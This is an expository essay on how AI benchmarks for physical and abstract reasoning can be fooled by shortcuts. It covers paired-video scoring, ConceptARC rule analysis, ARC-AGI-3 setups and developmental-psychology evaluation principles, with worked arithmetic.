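A test can keep questions that are easy to guess and score them so that guessing doesn't help. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al., 2025) presents 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events. Each video has a nearly identical partner with the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

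Suppose that a model ignores the videos and chooses the first option with probability p each time. The first option is right for one video and wrong for the other, so

chance of getting both right = p × (1 − p)

This is 25% when p is one half and lower for any other value. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero.

| How the model answers | Videos scored separately | Both required |
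|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Chooses the first option 80% of the time | 50% | 16% |
| Always gives the same answer to the same question | 50% | 0% |
| Knows a fifth of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest | 60% | 40% |

Unlike on GRASP, a tester could therefore tell a model that says yes to everything apart from one that guesses at random.

In 2025, people scored 92.9% on the pairs and the best open model scored 40.2%. As the last row shows, a model could reach that score by knowing about a fifth of the pairs and guessing on the rest. It could also do so by answering each video independently with about 63% accuracy, since 0.63² is about 0.40. The score alone doesn't show whether a model knows a few pairs well or many poorly.

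Requiring a correct answer for both videos in a pair rules out shortcuts that rely only on the text, because the text is the same for both. Some visual shortcuts can still work. If the video with more movement usually had the same answer across pairs, a model could learn that rule and get both right. The balanced sets of four videos in IntPhys guard against some cues of this kind in a way that a pair can't.

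### Current models and consistency

Current models answer some spatial questions far better than the models in the VSI-Bench studies did. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out how a scene changes when something in it moves. The scores below allow only a rough comparison between people and models because the two groups answered different subsets of the questions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | People |
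|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 94.2% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Distance thresholds, such as how many objects are near another | 85.6% | 80.6% | 71.3% |

People used a shortcut here. They were right on 84% of the questions whose answer stayed the same after the movement, but on 68.5% of those whose answer changed. When they missed a changed question about which object was in front, they always gave the answer that had been right before the movement. Questions with an unchanged answer can't show that anyone imagined the movement, so a careful tester would also report models' scores on the two groups separately.

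Models did less well on other tests from the same month. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11, but models' counting scores ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Every model failed the same 62% of the counting questions. A model's success on one set of spatial questions is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another, even when both involve a skill as basic as counting.

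A single score also doesn't show how often a model fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%.

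Consistency scoring requires a model to be right on every attempt, whereas the best-of-ten scoring used for Veo 3 counts only the best attempt. All five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. Consistency scores are lower partly because occasional errors compound. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, and 16 in a row 61% of the time. A few scattered mistakes can therefore explain the drop to 86%, even if the model is able to solve every variant. A robot that misplaces a glass once in 30 attempts will soon break one, so the drop still matters to anyone who relies on the model.

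How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results therefore measure how newer models do on questions that earlier models had missed, and their error rate on all easy questions is probably lower.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. This suggests that many failures happen when the model takes in the picture, before it starts reasoning. Testers measuring physical reasoning would need to check separately that the model saw the objects correctly, as GRASP did with its easier questions about color and direction. The exam provides little evidence about intuitive physics, since only 16 of its 544 questions are in the category that covers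 gravity and object permanence.

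## ConceptARC: correct answers reached by unintended rules

A model that answers "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench can score well without using the video. The problem is subtler in grid puzzles, where a model can study the puzzle and answer correctly using a rule that fits it but has nothing to do with the concept the designers meant to test.

### Puzzles based on core knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, called demonstrations. Within a puzzle, the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colors.

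Chollet based the puzzles on the core knowledge of objects, number and space that came up in the debate over V-JEPA. A solver needs to see a patch of cells as an object, compare small quantities, and recognize relations such as symmetry and containment.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC in 2024. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who checked the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Whether a model has reached "human level" therefore depends on which people take the test.

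ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023, uses simpler puzzles. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 problems.

### Four rules for one puzzle

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 problems. It asked each model for the output grid and for the rule in words, then compared the models' rules with rules people had written for the same problems in the 2023 study.

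In one puzzle, each grid contains several colored shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear.

| Solver | Stated rule, in short | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by color code, and remove the first two | Unintended |
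| o3 | Remove all the smallest shapes | Incorrect |

A rule is unintended if it fits every demonstration but relies on a pattern other than the intended one, and incorrect if it doesn't fit the demonstrations. Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations by coincidence but produced the wrong grid for the test.

Gemini could sort shapes by color because the models received each grid as text, with a digit for each color (1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on). The digits are arbitrary labels, but a model can treat them as quantities. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often and, if there are several, choose the one with the second-smallest digit. The invented rows below show how this rule can work and then fail.

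| Row of cells | Middle color | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 3 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 1 8 1 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 2 3 | 2 | 3 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows couldn't tell the rules apart. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule gave the right answer on the test grid as well.

Unintended rules were most common for the concept closest to object permanence, in which shapes overlap and the solver has to see one as continuing behind another. For this concept, 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across concepts. In one case, Claude identified the bottom shape as the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because a covered shape has cells missing. But it would fail if a hollow 5-by-5 frame lay on top of a solid 5-by-5 square and hid four of the square's cells. The frame would fill 16 of its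 25 cells and the square 21 of its 25, so the rule would put the frame at the bottom.

### How often the stated rule was the intended one

The table gives results for the text version, with models allowed to run Python code. The last three columns cover only problems answered with a correct grid.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
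| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 did slightly better than people on accuracy, but it stated the intended rule less often when its grid was right. About half of its 21-point lead over Claude came from problems that it solved with an unintended rule.

The human figure leaves out the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be considerably smaller than 18 points.

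People also saw colors rather than digits, so they had no color codes to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people who had to work from digits might use some of the same shortcuts. They reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results undermine this inference. This is a good reply, but the study still doesn't show that models are worse than people at finding abstractions when both are given the same material.

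### The same puzzles as images

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that early multimodal models did worse on ConceptARC when they had to read the grids from images. The 2025 models had the same weakness. Combining the rules each model stated for correct and incorrect grids lets us compare its accuracy with how often it stated the intended rule.

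| | Text, correct grid | Text, intended rule | Image, correct grid | Image, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 23% |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid or placing an object slightly off, affected between 49% and 77% of the image problems that Beger and colleagues could assess. Accuracy therefore understated how often the models had found the concept, just as toddlers' searches may understate what they know about a hidden ball. But the models also stated the intended rule less often with images than with text, so poor vision, or something else about images, seems to have made the rule harder to find.

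Accuracy on the text version overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the concept, but not how often Claude did. Claude solved some problems with unintended rules and failed about as many despite stating the intended one. Some of those failures had more to do with answer format than with reasoning. When Claude worked without Python, accepting answers in the wrong format raised its accuracy from 60% to 73%.

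Accuracy also depends on the size of the output. Counting puzzles usually need only a small grid, and o3 got 80% of them right, compared with 61% for people. Puzzles about removing stray cells require copying almost the whole grid, and o3 got 47% right, compared with 89% for people. Because the output sizes differ, these scores are not good evidence that o3 understands number far better than noise.

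### Whether a stated rule reveals how a model got its answer

This analysis assumes that the rule a model states is related to how it produced the grid. To check, Beger and colleagues compared each model's stated rules with its own grids and found that they matched in 92% to 98% of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong.

When a model's grid is correct and its stated rule is the intended one, the match between them is weak evidence that the model used that rule, because a correct grid fits the intended rule however the model found it. A wrong grid that follows from an odd rule is stronger evidence, since a model that had found the grid some other way would be less likely to state a rule that leads to the same mistake. Even so, a model could find a grid first and then make up a rule to fit it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls stated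 rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation, which seems right.

Stated rules also vary from one run to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the problems three times, each model's rule was classified the same way all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages were stable, so the study is better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves a particular puzzle.

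The classifications are open to dispute. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of rules. In one example of an unintended rule, from an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini removed cells next to a black area that connects to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a substitute for the concept, but connection to the edge is a reasonable definition of "outside" on a grid. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore reflect the models' preference for technical language.

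A better test changes the puzzle instead of relying on the model's description of it. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the intended rules unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The model therefore depended on the digits in some way. It may have used them as quantities, or it may have had more training on grids in that format. Shuffling which color each digit stands for would separate these explanations, because the format would stay the same.

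### Using a rule in more than one way

If a model has grasped a rule, it should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this with five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

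The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids right, but passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on only 1% to 8%. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 was 24 points behind Claude on the ordinary grids but about level with it on the five new tests.

Some of this drop comes from occasional errors compounding, as in *Humanity's First Exam*. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five. To see whether variety mattered, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single test, so repetition alone would have exposed most of these failures. The paper also reports no human scores on the five tests, so we don't know how far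 people's scores would drop.

*PotARCin* does make it harder to trust stated rules. Some models wrote a correct program for a rule and then made a mistake on another test of the same puzzle. When this happened, the program's output matched the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but a low figure was almost guaranteed because a correct program should not produce a wrong answer. The models also took each test in a separate conversation and had to work out the rule again each time. The result therefore shows only that a model that states a correct rule in one conversation may not follow it in another, which is weaker than showing that models contradict themselves.

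Testing each puzzle on more grids can also catch unintended rules, since a rule that fits by coincidence should eventually fail. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Its average accuracy was 63%, so if it had solved every grid when it found the right rule and none when it didn't, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of puzzles. Either its rules often worked for only some of the grids, or it made mistakes in applying good ones.

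Results from a much smaller model trained from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations give some support to the first explanation. The model solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles when it had three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58% when it had 24. Extra demonstrations rule out coincidental patterns, but they also give the model more training data.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Qwen3.5-27B's representations grouped puzzles more by the operation they required, such as recoloring or moving, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". This evidence doesn't depend on the model's own explanations, but the researchers haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

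### The gap between two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The models in the 2025 study are now far behind newer ones. According to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups and gives detailed results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

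| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model played the same games, so the low scores can't mean it was unable to work out their rules. The standard setup also requires the model to decide what to write down and then continue from those notes. Extra computing doesn't explain the gap, because the adapted runs cost less at every level of effort. The adapted setup only lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, and doesn't supply outside knowledge as the trained network did for the language models that controlled a robot arm.

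The dispute over which score to use began with an earlier model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with these two features turned on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

The standard score is suitable for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to cope with that setup, and keeping good notes is a useful ability. But the adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. It is also a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median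 person on 96% of levels.

Neither score shows whether a model's rules are the ones a person would use. Coincidental rules are less of a concern in the games, because a player who acts on a wrong rule soon sees it fail, whereas a ConceptARC solver gets no feedback. GPT-6 Astra's notes also give some idea of its rules. In them, the model used color codes to name parts of a game, as in an instruction to extend part 8 to a length of 3. This was a harmless use of the digits that had misled Gemini and Claude.

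## Testing rules borrowed from psychology, and where infants and models differ

Melanie Mitchell, whose research group produced the ConceptARC study, argues that AI evaluators should borrow their methods from the study of infants and animals. She made the case in a December 2025 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and then in an article, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). The developmental psychologist Michael Frank had made similar proposals in 2023, as had Voudouris and colleagues in 2025. Following these rules would have exposed many of the flaws in earlier machine tests. But the rules don't settle how hard an evaluator should look for a simpler explanation, and some work differently for a model than for an infant.

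### What the rules ask evaluators to do

| Mitchell's principle | What an evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases | Don't assume that a model has the abilities a person would need to behave the same way |
| Be skeptical of others' hypotheses and your own | Think of other strategies that could produce the behavior, and run controls for them |
| Design new variations of the test | Change features that shouldn't matter and see whether the score holds up |
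| Be curious about mechanisms | Find out how the system reaches its answers |
| Consider performance and competence | Check whether unrelated demands of the task are causing failures |
| Analyze failures and embrace negative results | Sort the errors by type, and report hypotheses that turned out wrong |

Mitchell illustrates anthropomorphic bias with photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys that expression signals terror, and the robot is running a program. As an example of error analysis, Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent.

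In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) recommends using developmental methods to find out what representations lie behind a model's behavior. Frank gave more specific rules in a thread posted the same year. The thread compares one answer from a language model to one measurement of one person. Asking one passer-by a question about graph theory would not show what humans can compute, so Frank calls for at least dozens of questions and dozens of answers. Frank also recommends that the questions be new to the model and worded in several ways, and that researchers argue explicitly that the task measures the ability in question.

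Frank also asks for a control task that is the same in every way except that it doesn't require that ability. For example, a test of whether a model understands false beliefs could include questions about an outdated photograph, which also misrepresents the world but involves nobody's mind. The hand that kept hold of the box in the 1993 infant experiment served the same purpose.

The rule about repeated answers doesn't apply to surprise scores, because they don't change when a model processes the same video again. Only new videos add information.

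Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to vary test conditions systematically so they can trace a failure to its source. They also tell researchers to test "all possible explanations" before concluding that a system has or lacks an ability. Taken literally, that is as impossible as Haith's demand that infant researchers exclude every perceptual explanation. A more workable rule is to test the explanations that someone can state precisely enough to predict a result.

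The rules can also conflict. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When they repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Under the rule about variations, this is evidence against the models having a general ability to draw analogies.

The researchers who first reported that ability replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which those models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Under the rule about competence, the drop may therefore be weak evidence about the models' ability to reason by analogy. A fair test would keep the shuffled alphabet but let the model count with a program.

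### Whether the simpler explanation should be the default

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. The argument for this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that people easily credit animals with higher faculties than they have. According to Mitchell, an official study in 1904 concluded that the abilities of the horse Clever Hans were genuine, and most experts believed it.

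But a rule that guards against only one kind of mistake makes the other more likely. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that AI researchers often doubt a language model's successes but rarely doubt its failures. In one of their examples, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering had to identify what was too big in a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model at first favored "jars", but after more repetitions it favored "glow sticks", the objects that had to fit inside. The weights and the question were the same, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to answer correctly.

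Unequal conditions can have the same effect. One study compared people and language models on sentences with nested clauses. The people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received none, and the models did worse. When a second researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". A little arithmetic supports this. The odds that a model has an ability, after a test, are

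odds after = odds before × (chance of the result with the ability ÷ chance of the result without it)

Suppose a skeptic puts the odds that a model has some ability at 1 to 4, and an enthusiast puts them at 4 to 1. On a poorly controlled test, 80% of models with the ability would pass, but so would 40% of models using a shortcut. A pass doubles the odds, to 1 to 2 for the skeptic and 8 to 1 for the enthusiast, so they still disagree. If a better control cuts the pass rate for models using a shortcut to 5%, a pass multiplies the original odds by 16. The skeptic is then at 4 to 1 and the enthusiast at 64 to 1, so both think the model probably has the ability.

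The same formula applies to failures. On the better test, a failure would lower the enthusiast's odds to about even. If the task were so awkward that 70% of models with the ability failed it, the enthusiast could reasonably stay at about 3 to 1. The default matters most when the test is poor, and improving the test is usually more useful than arguing about the default.

### What "simpler" means for a network

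Morgan's canon assumes we can rank explanations from lower to higher. In an animal, remembering particular cases ranks below working out a general rule. The ranking is less clear for a neural network, which can memorize on a scale no animal could.

One way to add two numbers between 0 and 99 and keep only the last two digits is to memorize a table of 10,000 answers. Another is to follow a rule that takes one line to write. Memorizing is simpler in Morgan's sense, even though the rule is much shorter to describe. Millière and Rathkopf describe a network, trained on sums of this type, that contained both memorized answers and a general method. The memorized answers interfered with the method, which hurt the network's performance on new sums until further training removed them.

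Hidden objects may be a similar case. "Things stay where they were" is a short rule, whereas a shortcut that works on 80% of videos might combine thousands of faint regularities in texture and motion. If so, it would be misleading to call the shortcut the simpler explanation, though it could still be the true one. We also can't tell what a model has learned from the simplicity of its training method. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) criticize the argument that language models must be relying on memorized patterns because their training objective is so simple.

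A more useful approach is to ask what each explanation predicts in a new situation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation* gives the example of a toddler who, after the COVID-19 pandemic, treated box-shaped objects as hand-sanitizer dispensers. At a real dispenser, the child would have behaved the same way whether recognizing what it was for or responding to its shape. An ordinary box distinguishes the two explanations because only a child responding to shape would treat it as a dispenser.

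Infant researchers also argue about how simple their displays should be. Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, defend the use of plain or animated events, which give researchers more control than everyday scenes. Tests that use these events have lower ecological validity, meaning that they resemble ordinary life less closely. Kominsky and colleagues accept that this is a real concern but don't think it justifies dismissing the results.

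AI tests involve the same trade-off, but plain displays aren't easier for both people and models, as the opposite results of people and V-JEPA on IntPhys and IntPhys 2 showed. Evaluators who want to know why a model fails need both plain and complex displays.

### Infants and models as subjects

Nearly all infants grow into adults who know that hidden objects persist. This gives some support to a rich interpretation of infants' looking, because the knowledge has to begin at some age, but we can't infer that age from what adults know. Piaget, Baillargeon and her critics all agreed that adults have this knowledge but disagreed about whether five-month-olds do. An early response could also come from a process that adult knowledge later replaces.

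A model has no known endpoint of this kind. Its developers may stop training it at any time, and more training might not have taught it object permanence. We therefore can't treat an early sign of the concept in a model as more credible because of what models of that type usually go on to learn.

In other ways, models are much better subjects than infants. A tester can show a model thousands of videos, while an infant would get bored. Trott (2026) explains in *How a model got its weights* that a language model typically starts with random weights, which training changes step by step. Developers can save copies during training and test each one, as Xu and Cai did with a video model. They could also train a second copy on videos in which nothing ever goes out of sight and see whether it still passes, but nobody could raise a child that way.

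The main disadvantage is that a model may have trained on the test. Even if it hasn't, it may piece together an answer from similar material, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. The infants in the 1985 experiment had presumably never seen a screen pass through a box, but language models have very probably trained on descriptions of that experiment. A model's correct answer about the screen is therefore weak evidence of what it would predict for an unfamiliar video.

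However many questions a model answers, it is still one subject. That is enough for a claim about that particular model, but a claim about a training method needs several models trained from different random starting weights. If each model gets its own set of pairs, the uncertainty in their average score is roughly

standard error = √[(s² + a(1 − a) ÷ n) ÷ k]

where k is the number of models, n is the number of pairs each one gets, a is their average accuracy, and s is how much the models' true accuracies vary. Suppose that a is 80% and s is 5 points.

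| Design | Standard error for the training method |
|---|---|
| One model, 1,000 pairs | 5.2 points |
| Five models, 200 pairs each | 2.6 points |

Both designs use 1,000 pairs, but the one with five models is twice as precise. The single-model design would still have an error of 5 points with a million pairs. Infant researchers rarely make the mistake of testing one baby many times and generalizing the result to all babies.

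### Claims about abilities and claims about internal models

Some disagreements about what a model understands are about what "understands" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish two main kinds of account. Understanding consists in what a system can do on an ability-based account, and in what the system has inside, such as a representation that mirrors how the world works, on a model-based one.

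Their example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, and someone who looks at the programs' contents will prefer EQUATION.

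An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION if the test includes new cases. If LOOK-UP's table covers only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 meters. Varying the test is therefore useful on either account, though on a model-based account even a perfect score is only indirect evidence.

Chen and colleagues describe a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Another network, trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, represented the state of the board. However, a representation isn't enough for understanding if it has no effect on what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understood gravity if their brain encoded Newton's law but they kept misapplying it. The probes that found information about impossible events in video models didn't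 show that the models use that information.

Under the framework, evaluators should also specify which system their claims are about. GPT-6 Astra scored differently on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes than when it retained its earlier reasoning. These scores don't contradict each other, because the same trained model had different resources in each case.

### Checking a claim of object permanence

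Suppose a developer says a video model has object permanence because it scores 80% on matched pairs of videos. In both videos, a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out. When the screen drops, the ball is there in the possible video and missing in the impossible one. The model had a higher error for the missing ball in 160 of 200 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%.

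As a claim about ability, this means the model predicts that a hidden ball still exists. The checks below start with the easiest, and the last two apply only to broader claims.

| | Check | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix all settings in advance and test untrained networks too | The model drops to about 50%, or untrained networks also score about 80% |
| 2 | Blank out every frame that shows the ball before it is hidden | The model still scores about 80% |
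| 3 | Add pairs that start with no ball, so that an empty floor is the possible ending | The model scores about 20% on these pairs |
| 4 | Let the ball roll out from behind the screen and leave the stage in full view | The model still has a higher error for the empty floor |
| 5 | Measure the error at the time and place of the violation | The model's advantage there disappears |
| 6 | Make new videos after training ends, with unfamiliar balls and screens | The score falls to about 50%, although the model can detect the new balls |
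| 7 | Train a comparison model on the same videos, with a memory too short to span the hidden period | The comparison model does equally well |
| 8 | For a claim about an internal model, find the representation of the hidden ball and alter it | The model's predictions don't change |
| 9 | For a claim about the training method, retrain from several random starts | Most of the copies score about 50% |

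Blanking out the frames that show whether there was a ball is a control like putting blinders on Clever Hans. If a model still scores high, it must be using something else in the video. A drop to 50% is less informative, because the blank frames may have confused the model. The pairs that start with no ball avoid this problem because they use ordinary videos. A model that just finds balls easier to predict than empty floors in 80% of scenes would score 80% on the original pairs and 20% on the pairs that start with no ball, an average of 50%.

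The case where the ball leaves in full view tests the explanation Meltzoff and Moore proposed for infants. A model that only compares the final scene with its memory of an earlier one would have a higher error for the empty floor whether or not the ball had left. A model that predicts the ball will still be there only if it stayed behind the screen should have a lower error for the empty floor once the ball has gone.

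The table omits failure on other kinds of task, such as steering a robot arm to the hidden ball, because it wouldn't refute the claim on its own. A tester would first have to check that the model can do the task when the ball is visible.

If the claim survives, the 40 pairs that the model got wrong can show how far it extends. Suppose that the ball was hidden for more than three seconds in 60 of the 200 pairs, and that the model got 30 of those right, which is no better than guessing. It then got 130 of the other 140 right, or 93%, even though its overall score was 80%. The developer could claim that the model expects a ball to persist for up to three seconds in scenes like these. A tester could check whether memory is the limit by having the model retain something else for more than three seconds, such as the color of a light that has gone out.
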